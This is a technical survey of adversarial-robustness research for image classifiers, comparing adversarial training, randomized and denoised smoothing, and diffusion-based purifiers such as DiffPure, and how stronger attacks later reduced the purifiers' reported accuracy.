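Two papers report higher scores on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained very large networks on DataComp-1B, a collection of images from the web. To save computation, they trained first on 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels and then on far fewer at higher resolutions, with two or three attack steps per image. In 2025, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reported a slightly higher score using artificial images.

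| Dataset | Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse, added to the network above | 2024 | 93.63% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | MeanSparse | 2024 | 78.86% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet | Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet | *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* | 2025 | – | 71.54% |

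RobustBench limits perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 4/255 on ImageNet, so its scores do not show that ImageNet is nearly as easy to defend as CIFAR-10.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training runs an attack at every training step. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten attack steps make a training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Large networks and huge datasets multiply the computation further. By comparison, MagNet's tiny autoencoders could train very quickly.

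Versions of adversarial training that use less compute can fail abruptly as perturbations grow. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several on a small network trained on CIFAR-10. One of them, FreeAT, had 40% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, not far below the 47% of ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, FreeAT had 0% accuracy and PGD training had 22%.

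Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, so it made more than two and a half times as many errors. *VanillaBench* compares 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models lost 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because no figure was available for the same one, but the average loss on CIFAR-10 was almost the same, 7.9 points, when the designs matched exactly.

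Newer robust models lose less clean accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 model with the highest clean accuracy combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and scores 4.3 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design.

The third drawback is weak protection against kinds of changes the classifier was not trained on. Athalye and colleagues caution that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench's L∞ ranking with L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, including the elastic-net attack that defeated MagNet, and reports failures that the usual L∞ test does not reveal. The largest model from Wang and colleagues had 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 70.4% under L2 attacks, but only 46.7% under L1 attacks. The limits on the size of the changes are not directly comparable across the three measures, but the L∞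 figure alone would lead a user to expect too much protection against other attacks.

### The case for a reformer

A reformer avoids several of these drawbacks. An operator can add one to an existing classifier without retraining it, which matters when the classifier is very large or belongs to someone else. The same reformer can serve many classifiers that take similar images. It can also train on normal images alone, so its designer does not have to decide which kind of attack to expect. *TARO*, the recent paper on a diffusion-based purifier, makes much the same case against adversarial training.

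The first two advantages are about convenience, and an adaptive attack does not remove them but can make them worthless. HGD was easy to attach to a classifier and hardly affected clean accuracy, yet PGD on the complete system reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

Reformers can also lose less clean accuracy than adversarial training whatever the attack, because clean accuracy does not depend on the attacker. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the two-scale version of TARO lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.4%, while the adversarially trained classifiers in the same comparison had 87.5–88.6%. But reformers do not always have this advantage. PixelDefend lowered clean accuracy by about seven points, roughly as much as adversarial training.

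Training a reformer without choosing an attack is only a partial advantage, because the reformer can still work much better against some kinds of change than others. MagNet stopped most C&W examples but few elastic-net ones. TARO's two-scale version had 88.3% accuracy under an L∞ attack but 69.2% under an L2 attack, where classifiers with L2 adversarial training had 85–86%. An extra penalty raised TARO's L2 figure to 89.0%, but the designers say such settings must be chosen carefully for each kind of attack. Another version includes a model of adversarial changes that has to be trained on examples of attacks, so it loses the advantage altogether.

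TARO's 88.3% accuracy under attack is far above the 65–66% of the adversarially trained classifiers in its L∞ comparison, but those classifiers are older and weaker than the current record holders, and the attack on TARO used a simplified gradient for the purifier. When TARO's designers ran AutoAttack through the whole purification process and averaged over its random draws, accuracy fell to 71.1% on a sample of 128 images. Published figures for adversarial training have usually changed much less under stronger attacks.

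A strong purifier also moves computation from training to use. TARO runs a diffusion model repeatedly for every image it cleans, whereas an adversarially trained classifier takes no longer to label an image than an ordinary classifier of the same size. An operator who handles billions of images may therefore save no computation overall by avoiding adversarial training.

### Combining the two

The 2018 re-test showed little benefit from putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Adding PixelDefend brought no improvement over adversarial training alone, probably because the attack got past the purifier and left only the classifier's own robustness. Adding thermometer encoding, another kind of preprocessing, made the result worse.

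More recent additions work inside the classifier instead of cleaning the image. MeanSparse gained 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. The comparison in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* includes a plug-in defence called FTA2C, which seemed to help when tested with familiar attacks:

| CIFAR-10 test | Adversarial training | With FTA2C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.57% | 86.36% |
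| PGD, 20 steps | 51.58% | 52.70% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 49.83% | 51.07% |
| C&W | 51.60% | 52.22% |
| AutoAttack | 48.18% | 48.10% |

The plug-in raised accuracy under PGD and C&W, but the gain disappeared under AutoAttack and clean accuracy fell by more than a point.

TARO's main tests pair the purifier with ordinary classifiers, so they do not show whether a modern purifier would improve a robust classifier. Showing that it does would require attacking the complete system and finding that it outperforms both the robust classifier alone and the purifier with an ordinary classifier.

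## 2019 to 2022: adding noise before denoising, and what can be proved

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the image within a stated limit alters the label, so it does not rely on surviving attacks. The defender can get such a proof for a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier by adding random noise to the image before denoising it, and repeating this many times.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

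Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a way of turning any classifier f into a new classifier g:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c )

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. In practice, the defender makes many noisy copies of the image, runs f on each one and returns the most common label.

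Suppose that f gives noisy copies of x a certain label with probability p, and p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives that label to every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x, where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is about 0.32. Raising p to 0.99 extends it to 0.58. Two earlier teams had proved smaller radii for the same method. Without knowing more about f than p, nobody can prove a larger one for a two-label problem.

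### Why the attacker's knowledge does not matter

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. If an attacker adds a change δ to x, the cloud moves by δ but keeps its shape. The overlap between the original and shifted clouds limits how much the share of copies that receive a given label can change, for any f.

The proof finds the classifier for which that share falls fastest. This worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the original label on the near side. For x to receive that label with probability p, the boundary must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away. After the attack, the probability is

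Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, a change of length 0.2 leaves the original label with at least 68% of the votes. At a length of 0.32 the share can fall to one half, and the guarantee ends.

This calculation covers every change shorter than R, so it holds even if the attacker knows all the parameters of f and has unlimited computing power. The defender only has to draw the noise after the attacker has settled on an image, because an attacker who knew a finite sample of noise in advance could exploit it.

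A reformer without added noise has no such guarantee, because its output for x places no limit on its output for a slightly different image. The reformers in the earlier two-dimensional example all reproduced natural inputs perfectly, but one allowed a successful attack of length 1.0 and another of only 0.05. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 distinguishes them, because the first leads to the correct label on 99.997% of noisy copies of (1, 0) and the second on only 58%. Since the classifier in that example is linear, the formula converts these percentages into the exact radii, 1.0 and 0.05.

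### Estimating the probability

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. They set the bound so that the procedure certifies a false radius at most 0.1% of the time. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the winning label, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.320 to 0.316. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

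The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ. MagNet's training on CIFAR-10 used noise with σ = 0.025. Smoothing with that little noise could certify a radius of at most 0.095, even with 100,000 copies. This is far less than the average change of 0.45 that defeated MagNet, so a useful certificate needs much stronger noise.

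Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Unlike robust accuracy measured with an attack, it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. They had to train the classifier on noisy images to reach these figures. With σ at 0.25, the noise added to a 224-by-224 colour image has a typical length of 97, and ordinary classifiers are not trained on images this noisy.

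### Denoised smoothing

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, used this to protect classifiers without retraining them:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(D(x + η)) = c )

where D is the denoiser and f is now the unchanged classifier.

They list MagNet and HGD among the input-cleaning defences that attackers had broken. Their own denoiser's task is easier because it only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not detect or undo the attacker's change. A poor denoiser lowers p and shrinks the certified radius, but the certificate remains valid.

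Salman and colleagues tried two training losses. One was the mean squared error between the denoised and clean images, and the other was a stability loss, which penalises the denoiser when the classifier labels the denoised image differently from the clean one. Like HGD's loss, the stability loss produced odd-looking images but better classification. On ImageNet they trained with squared error first and then with the stability loss, to save computation.

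With ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, smoothing alone certified 4% of images at a radius of 0.5, and adding the denoiser raised this to 33%. A classifier trained on noise reached 52%. The gap between these last two methods widened at larger radii. At 1.0, the denoiser gave 14% and training on noise gave 39%.

The defender does not need access to the classifier's parameters. When Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using other classifiers as stand-ins, certified accuracy at 0.5 was 31%, almost as high as with access to them. They also put denoisers in front of the commercial image-recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and certified more images than with smoothing alone, though they tested only 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each.

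### One step of a diffusion model

A better denoiser should give larger certificates, and by 2022 very good denoisers were freely available in the form of diffusion models. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To learn to do this, it is trained on images with many different amounts of noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser without further training.

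The only adjustment concerns scale. Smoothing produces x + η, but a diffusion model expects an image of the form

√α · x + √(1 − α) · (noise with standard deviation 1)

where α depends on the step, or timestep, of the diffusion process. Multiplying x + η by √α gives the right form if

σ² = (1 − α)/α

For example, if σ is 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8. The defender then proceeds as follows:

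1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and multiply the result by √α.
2. Run the diffusion model once, at the matching timestep, to estimate the clean image.
3. Classify the estimate.
4. Repeat with new noise, 10,000 times for an ImageNet image or 100,000 times for a CIFAR-10 image, and calculate the radius from the votes.

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on images denoised in a single step, although diffusion models make their best pictures in many. The single estimate, like the output of any good denoiser, is a blurry average that stays mostly faithful to the original. The standard multi-step process adds fresh noise at every step and fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object, which they call hallucination. The fresh noise seems to be much of the problem, because a multi-step method that adds none did better than the single step. With one CIFAR-10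 classifier and σ at 0.5, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 64% to 73%, but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

Training a diffusion model on many noise levels also helps. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

On ImageNet, the method certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, more than twice the figure for Salman and colleagues' denoiser and 14 percentage points above the best earlier certified defence. Part of the gain came from a much stronger classifier trained on extra data. But on CIFAR-10, a smaller classifier trained without extra data did nearly as well after Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned it on denoised images. It certified 63.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 65.5% for the larger classifier.

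### Later results

Most later work tries to reduce the harm from imperfect denoising. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) runs the multi-step process 40 times on each noisy copy and takes a vote, so that an occasional hallucination does less damage. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes about 1% of the ImageNet classifier's parameters on denoised images, but leaves out those that no longer look like their original class. It identifies these by checking whether the classifier still gives the right label. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the noise that leads to the worst denoising errors and trains the classifier on the results.

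In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) use the diffusion model itself as the classifier. It tries to denoise the image once for each possible label and picks the label that gives the smallest error.

These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, by L2 radius:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, trained on noise | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
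| Salman and colleagues | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Jang and colleagues | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

And on CIFAR-10:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, trained on noise | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
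| Salman and colleagues | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | – |
| Jang and colleagues | 80.3 | – | 54.5 | 39.9 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Small differences between rows mean little. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, which leaves a margin of error of about nine points. Results also depend on the classifier and test images. At a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' method scored 71.1% in their own paper and 74.0% when Xiao and colleagues re-ran it. It scored 61.0% in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025), which used a smaller classifier.

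The rows also combine different noise levels, so no single system achieves all the figures in one. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show the trade-off:

| σ | Clean images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros appear because the certified radius cannot exceed 0.8 with 10,000 copies and σ at 0.25. To certify a larger radius, a defender has to add more noise and accept more mistakes on ordinary images. The classifier on its own was 88.6% accurate.

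### How much the certificates cover

The certified radii are small. An L2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel value by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which proposes a multi-step version, says smoothing can still "only certify against small attacks". Even so, an L2 change of 0.5 is slightly more than the average change that defeated MagNet on CIFAR-10, and smoothing can now certify about two-thirds of the images at that distance.

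The proof also applies to L2 distance and covers little of what an L∞ attacker may do. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 allows L2 changes of up to about 1.7, which is larger than every radius in the table. On ImageNet, even a certificate of 3.0 covers only changes of up to about two levels per colour value, half of RobustBench's limit. These certified accuracies therefore can't be compared with the L∞ scores of adversarial training.

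*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how other kinds of noise can certify other distances, but also notes a line of negative results about smoothing. Salman and colleagues point out that their denoiser could be trained on such noise, for example uniform noise for L1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3.0, up from 29% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But it treats the network as locally linear rather than relying on sampling alone, so its figures depend partly on how accurate that approximation is.

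Certification is slow because every noisy copy needs its own pass through the denoiser and classifier. Lei and colleagues timed several methods on one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies. Carlini and colleagues' method took almost four minutes, and DensePure took 52 minutes with only five denoising runs per copy. Lei and colleagues trained a single network to denoise and classify, which cut the time to six seconds, with 62.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. But because this network has no separate reformer, an operator cannot simply attach it to an existing classifier.

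*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates that need no sampling, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high where security is critical. Lowering that chance requires still more copies.

Labelling an image without calculating a radius is much faster. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. But the procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions by finding a change, just inside the certified radius, that leaves the right label with barely half the votes. The certificate still holds, because the true majority has not changed, but the user gets no label.

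## 2021 to 2026: diffusion models as purifiers, and how they were re-tested

Certified denoising comes with a proof, but the proof covers only small changes and requires thousands of noisy copies of each image. Other researchers gave up the proof, purified each image once with a diffusion model, and tested the defence against attacks at the usual limit of 8/255. In the first tests, its accuracy under attack was higher than that of adversarial training, but later attacks reduced it to well below that level.

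### How DiffPure works

*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) was an early attempt. It cleaned images by following a network's estimate of the score, which points towards more probable images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the purifier that most later work tests. DiffPure puts a ready-made diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier and works in three steps.

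1. Choose a time t* between 0 and 1, and mix the image x with Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation 1:

   x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

2. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from t* back to 0. Each small step changes the image as follows:

   x ← x + ½b · (x + 2s(x, t)) + √b · z

3. Give the result to the classifier.

The number α starts at 1 and falls as t* grows, so a larger t* adds more noise. In step 2, b sets the size of the step, s is the network's estimate of the score at time t, and z is fresh random noise. The score term moves the image towards more probable images, and the term ½b · x makes up for the fading that √α caused.

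On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 and took 100 reverse steps. With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90 and gives the noise a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels relative to the image. The attacker can change each value by at most 8 levels. The noise is about seven times as strong as that used to train MagNet on CIFAR-10.

DiffPure does the same job as MagNet's reformer, but with a far better model of the data than MagNet's tiny local filter. It is also random, so purifying the same image twice gives different results.

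DiffPure makes classification much slower. On one graphics processor, Nie and colleagues measured 0.055 seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 image without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it, about 190 times as long. At that rate, classifying the 10,000 test images one by one would take 29 hours instead of nine minutes. The time grows in proportion to t*, and they concluded that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use.

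### The case for adding noise

Nie and colleagues argue that adversarial changes are small local structures, which noise should wash out before it destroys the larger shapes that determine the label. They support this with a theorem. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noise up to time t, and q_t the same for attacked images. Then

KL(p_t ‖ q_t) never increases as t grows

where KL is the measure of difference that also appears in MagNet's divergence detectors. Once the two distributions are close enough, the reverse process starts from much the same place for both, and should return clean images for both.

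The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If an attack changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, its L2 length is about 1.7 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The noise at t* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.17 in any one direction, so the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images are still about ten standard deviations apart. Anyone who knew both images could tell the noisy versions apart almost perfectly, so the noise hides the attack only from a purifier that lacks this information. Randomized smoothing cannot certify robustness to an attack of this size for the same reason. With that much noise and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius it can certify is about 0.64, well below the attack's length of 1.7.

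Adding more noise would hide more of the attack but also more of the picture. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The bound holds with high probability if the score estimates stay below a fixed size. Nie and colleagues use it to argue for a small t*, since the last two terms grow with t*. But the bound is lowest at t* = 0, where there is no purification and the bound equals the size of the attack. It therefore gives a reason to limit the noise but doesn't show that adding noise helps.

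In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy peaked at an intermediate value of t*.

### The published results

With t* at 0.1, DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, trained without extra data, scored 65.24% under the same attack. On ImageNet, at 4/255, DiffPure scored 40.93% with a ResNet-50, against 37.89% for adversarial training. Nie and colleagues used 512 images for these tests because attacking the purifier was slow.

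DiffPure also seemed to solve the problem of attacks not seen in training. In another CIFAR-10 test, which used L2 attacks with a limit of 1, an ordinary classifier behind DiffPure had 70.9% accuracy, compared with 19.2% for a classifier trained against L∞ attacks.

These were white-box tests, unlike many of the early tests of reformers, and the main difficulty was obtaining the gradient. Ordinary software computes gradients by storing every intermediate result in the network, which takes too much memory for 100 runs of a large diffusion model. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation that retraces the purification backwards and computes the gradient along the way. This needs little memory, but the gradient is exact only if the numerical solution is accurate. They checked the method on a simple Gaussian example, where the error shrank as the steps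 got smaller.

The DiffPure paper also reported a check for misleading gradients. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 85.42%, compared with 70.64% under AutoAttack. If the gradients had been useless, Square Attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did. DiffPure passed this check, but the gradients were still much worse than they could have been.

### Lee and Kim's shortcut

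Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient through a shorter version of the purifier that fits in memory, for example one with five steps. The defender still runs the full version, and the attack counts as a success only if it works on the full version.

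Under 200 steps of PGD with 20 random draws per step (the EOT method), DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used gradients from the shortened process. Only the gradient had changed, so the adjoint method had overstated DiffPure's accuracy under attack by about 28 points.

The choice of attack also mattered. DiffPure kept 63.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which most papers treat as the stronger test, even with the better gradients. Lee and Kim note that AutoAttack may not suit randomised defences, and recommend PGD with EOT for purifiers of this kind. PGD with EOT cut the robust accuracy of Yoon, Hwang and Lee's 2021 purifier to 33.48%, from 66.91% under BPDA.

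Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a 2022 purifier that adds guidance to the reverse process, pulling the image back towards the input so that it keeps the right content. They compared it with an unguided version and with guidance based on SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD through the shortened process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
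| Squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Under BPDA, guidance raises clean accuracy and hardly changes robust accuracy. Under the better attack, however, guidance sharply lowers robust accuracy. This is probably because the input contains the attacker's change, so anything that pulls the output towards the input also brings that change back.

Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together. But when Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of a robust classifier, its robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%, and more noise lowered it to 52.97%. A plausible explanation is that the classifier had learned to handle attacked images but not the errors the purifier adds.

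Lee and Kim then designed a better purifier. It cleans the image eight times, adding little noise at first and more later, and takes a vote over ten runs. It scored 55.82% on CIFAR-10, nine points more than DiffPure but about ten fewer than adversarial training with a similar classifier.

Other attacks produced similar figures for DiffPure. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. It adds a loss at intermediate purification steps and reported 46.88%. Li, Sun and colleagues, who proposed a rival purifier in *ADBM* (2024), measured 45.83%.

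### DiffBreak: steering the purifier

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that the problem is more basic than poor gradients. An attacker can influence how the diffusion model purifies an image, although defenders had treated the model as a fixed filter. The model's score estimates come from a neural network, and each one depends on the image at that step. By changing the input, the attacker changes every later estimate and can steer the process towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

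Their theorem states formally that an attack that follows the gradient through the purifier optimises the distribution of the purifier's outputs. The notation treats the network's parameters as if they depended on the input, although they stay fixed. The theorem explains why an attacker needs no special technique beyond correct gradients. Only experiments can show how far an attacker can steer the process with a change of 8/255.

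Steering can work even with the best possible denoiser, because such a denoiser can magnify small changes to inputs that lie between clusters of data. A small change at the start can therefore determine which kind of image the process ends with.

Kassis and colleagues used checkpointing to get exact gradients. The attacker runs the purifier once and stores only the image after each step. The attacker then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time, finding its derivative and discarding the intermediate results. Others had already used checkpointing, but Kassis and colleagues found faults in their code. For example, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different times from the forward pass, and some attacks averaged over too few random draws.

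With these gradient faults corrected, ten attack steps were enough to cut DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% and GDMP's to 19.53%, when each attacked image was purified and classified once. Adding techniques such as DiffAttack's intermediate losses gave the attack no consistent benefit when the gradients were correct.

The effect was greatest on MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds the image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Because the guidance is a gradient, the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. MimicDiffusion had seemed to keep 92.67% accuracy when attacks omitted these derivatives, but it kept only 25.78% when they were included, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

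### One purification, the worst of ten, or a vote

Because purification is random, a classifier can label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Kassis and colleagues therefore criticise tests that purify each final image only once, and they use two other rules. Under the worst-case rule, the attack succeeds if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong label. Under majority voting, the defender purifies the image ten times and returns the most common label.

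The two can give very different results. Suppose each purification of an image has a 15% chance of leading to a wrong label. Over ten purifications, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, while the chance of six or more is about 0.1%.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 17.19% accuracy under the worst-case rule and 39.45% with majority voting. GDMP kept 7.03% and 16.8%.

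The worst-case figure matters if the attacker can keep trying without penalty. Someone sending spam can submit the same picture many times and needs only one to get through, whereas a login system may block the user after a few failures. The test also checked ten purifications after every attack step and stopped at the first error, so the attacker had far more than ten chances, and 17.19% is not the chance that DiffPure labels a single submission correctly. Majority voting is a fairer measure of how well the purifier can do, although it needs ten times as much computation, and DiffPure already needs a lot.

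### The low-frequency attack

With majority voting, DiffPure still had some resistance to changes within 8/255, so Kassis and colleagues tried a low-frequency attack instead. It passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters whose weights can be adjusted separately at each pixel. This spreads the changes over neighbouring pixels, in broad patches instead of fine speckle.

The attack keeps the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images below 0.05, instead of applying the 8/255 limit. LPIPS uses a neural network's responses to estimate how different two images look. Kassis and colleagues chose this threshold because earlier work had found differences of that size hard to notice.

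DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with a vote over 128 purifications. On ImageNet it was 0% with all three classifiers. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure reached only 0.78%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because individual pixels may have changed by much more than 8 levels. They show that DiffPure's robustness depends on how the attack changes the image, although it was supposed to need no assumptions about the attack.

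The earlier Gaussian example may explain this, since a denoiser removes little of a change in a direction where the data vary a lot. Natural images differ greatly in broad areas of light and colour, so a change of that kind looks like part of the picture.

### Exact gradients and fifty purifications

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also used checkpointing, but counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on average over many fresh purifications. They point out that an attack that stops at its first success may have succeeded by chance on one purification, without finding a reliably adversarial image.

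They saved each attacked image and purified it 50 times, which made the results much more consistent. In three repeats on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification and from 55% to 58% with 50. When they applied the stricter rule to images from DiffAttack, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, well above the 46.88% that *DiffAttack* reported.

On 510 CIFAR-10 images, their own attack left DiffPure with 42.75%. The main tests of DiffPure at 8/255 now compare as follows:

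| Test | Gradients | Verdict from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | One purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 | 42.75% |

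The figures below the first row are close together. With about 500 images, chance alone can shift a result by four points either way, and the majority-vote test used a larger classifier. Three teams wrote their own attacks, so the agreement is reassuring. It also suggests that Lee and Kim's low-compute approximation had already exposed most of the weakness.

Even so, approximations can fail badly. Against the same purifier, BPDA left 86.08% accuracy when Du and colleagues averaged over 50 purifications. The adjoint method left 91.67% on a smaller sample, so it had almost no effect.

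DiffPure resists L2 attacks much better than L∞ attacks. At an L2 limit of 0.5, Du and colleagues measured 77.65% robust accuracy, and Lee and Kim measured 79.45%. This may be because the L2 attacks are smaller relative to DiffPure's noise. An L2 change of 0.5 is about three standard deviations of that noise, while the largest change within the L∞ limit of 8/255 is about ten.

Du and colleagues found less robustness in two other purifiers. One uses a diffusion model with discrete time steps and kept 35.29%. The other is energy-based: a network U gives every image an energy, which is low for images like the training data, and the purifier moves the image downhill with some added noise:

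x ← x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + η · z

Here η sets the step size and z is random noise. The purifier repeats this step 1,500 times, and its published accuracy under BPDA was 54.90%. Hill, who helped design the purifier, later worked on the new attack. Exact gradients could not previously be computed because ordinary software ran out of memory after 150 steps. Checkpointing made them possible by keeping memory use constant, though it roughly doubled the running time.

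The attack with exact gradients reduced accuracy to 6.08%, but it was run on a retrained copy of the purifier. Each purification step already uses a gradient of the energy, so the attacker needs second derivatives. The original network has piecewise-linear activations, whose second derivative is 0, so even exact gradients carry little information about the purifier. Du and colleagues trained the copy with smooth activations. Under BPDA, the copy scored 49.8% and the original 53.5%, which suggests that the two defences are similar and that a lack of useful gradients protected the original. Nobody has shown directly that the original is as weak as the copy.

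### The defenders' replies

Newer purifiers try to answer these attacks. *TARO*, the 2026 purifier from the section on adversarial training, doesn't run the reverse process. It repeatedly adjusts the image towards a target built from two denoised versions:

target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

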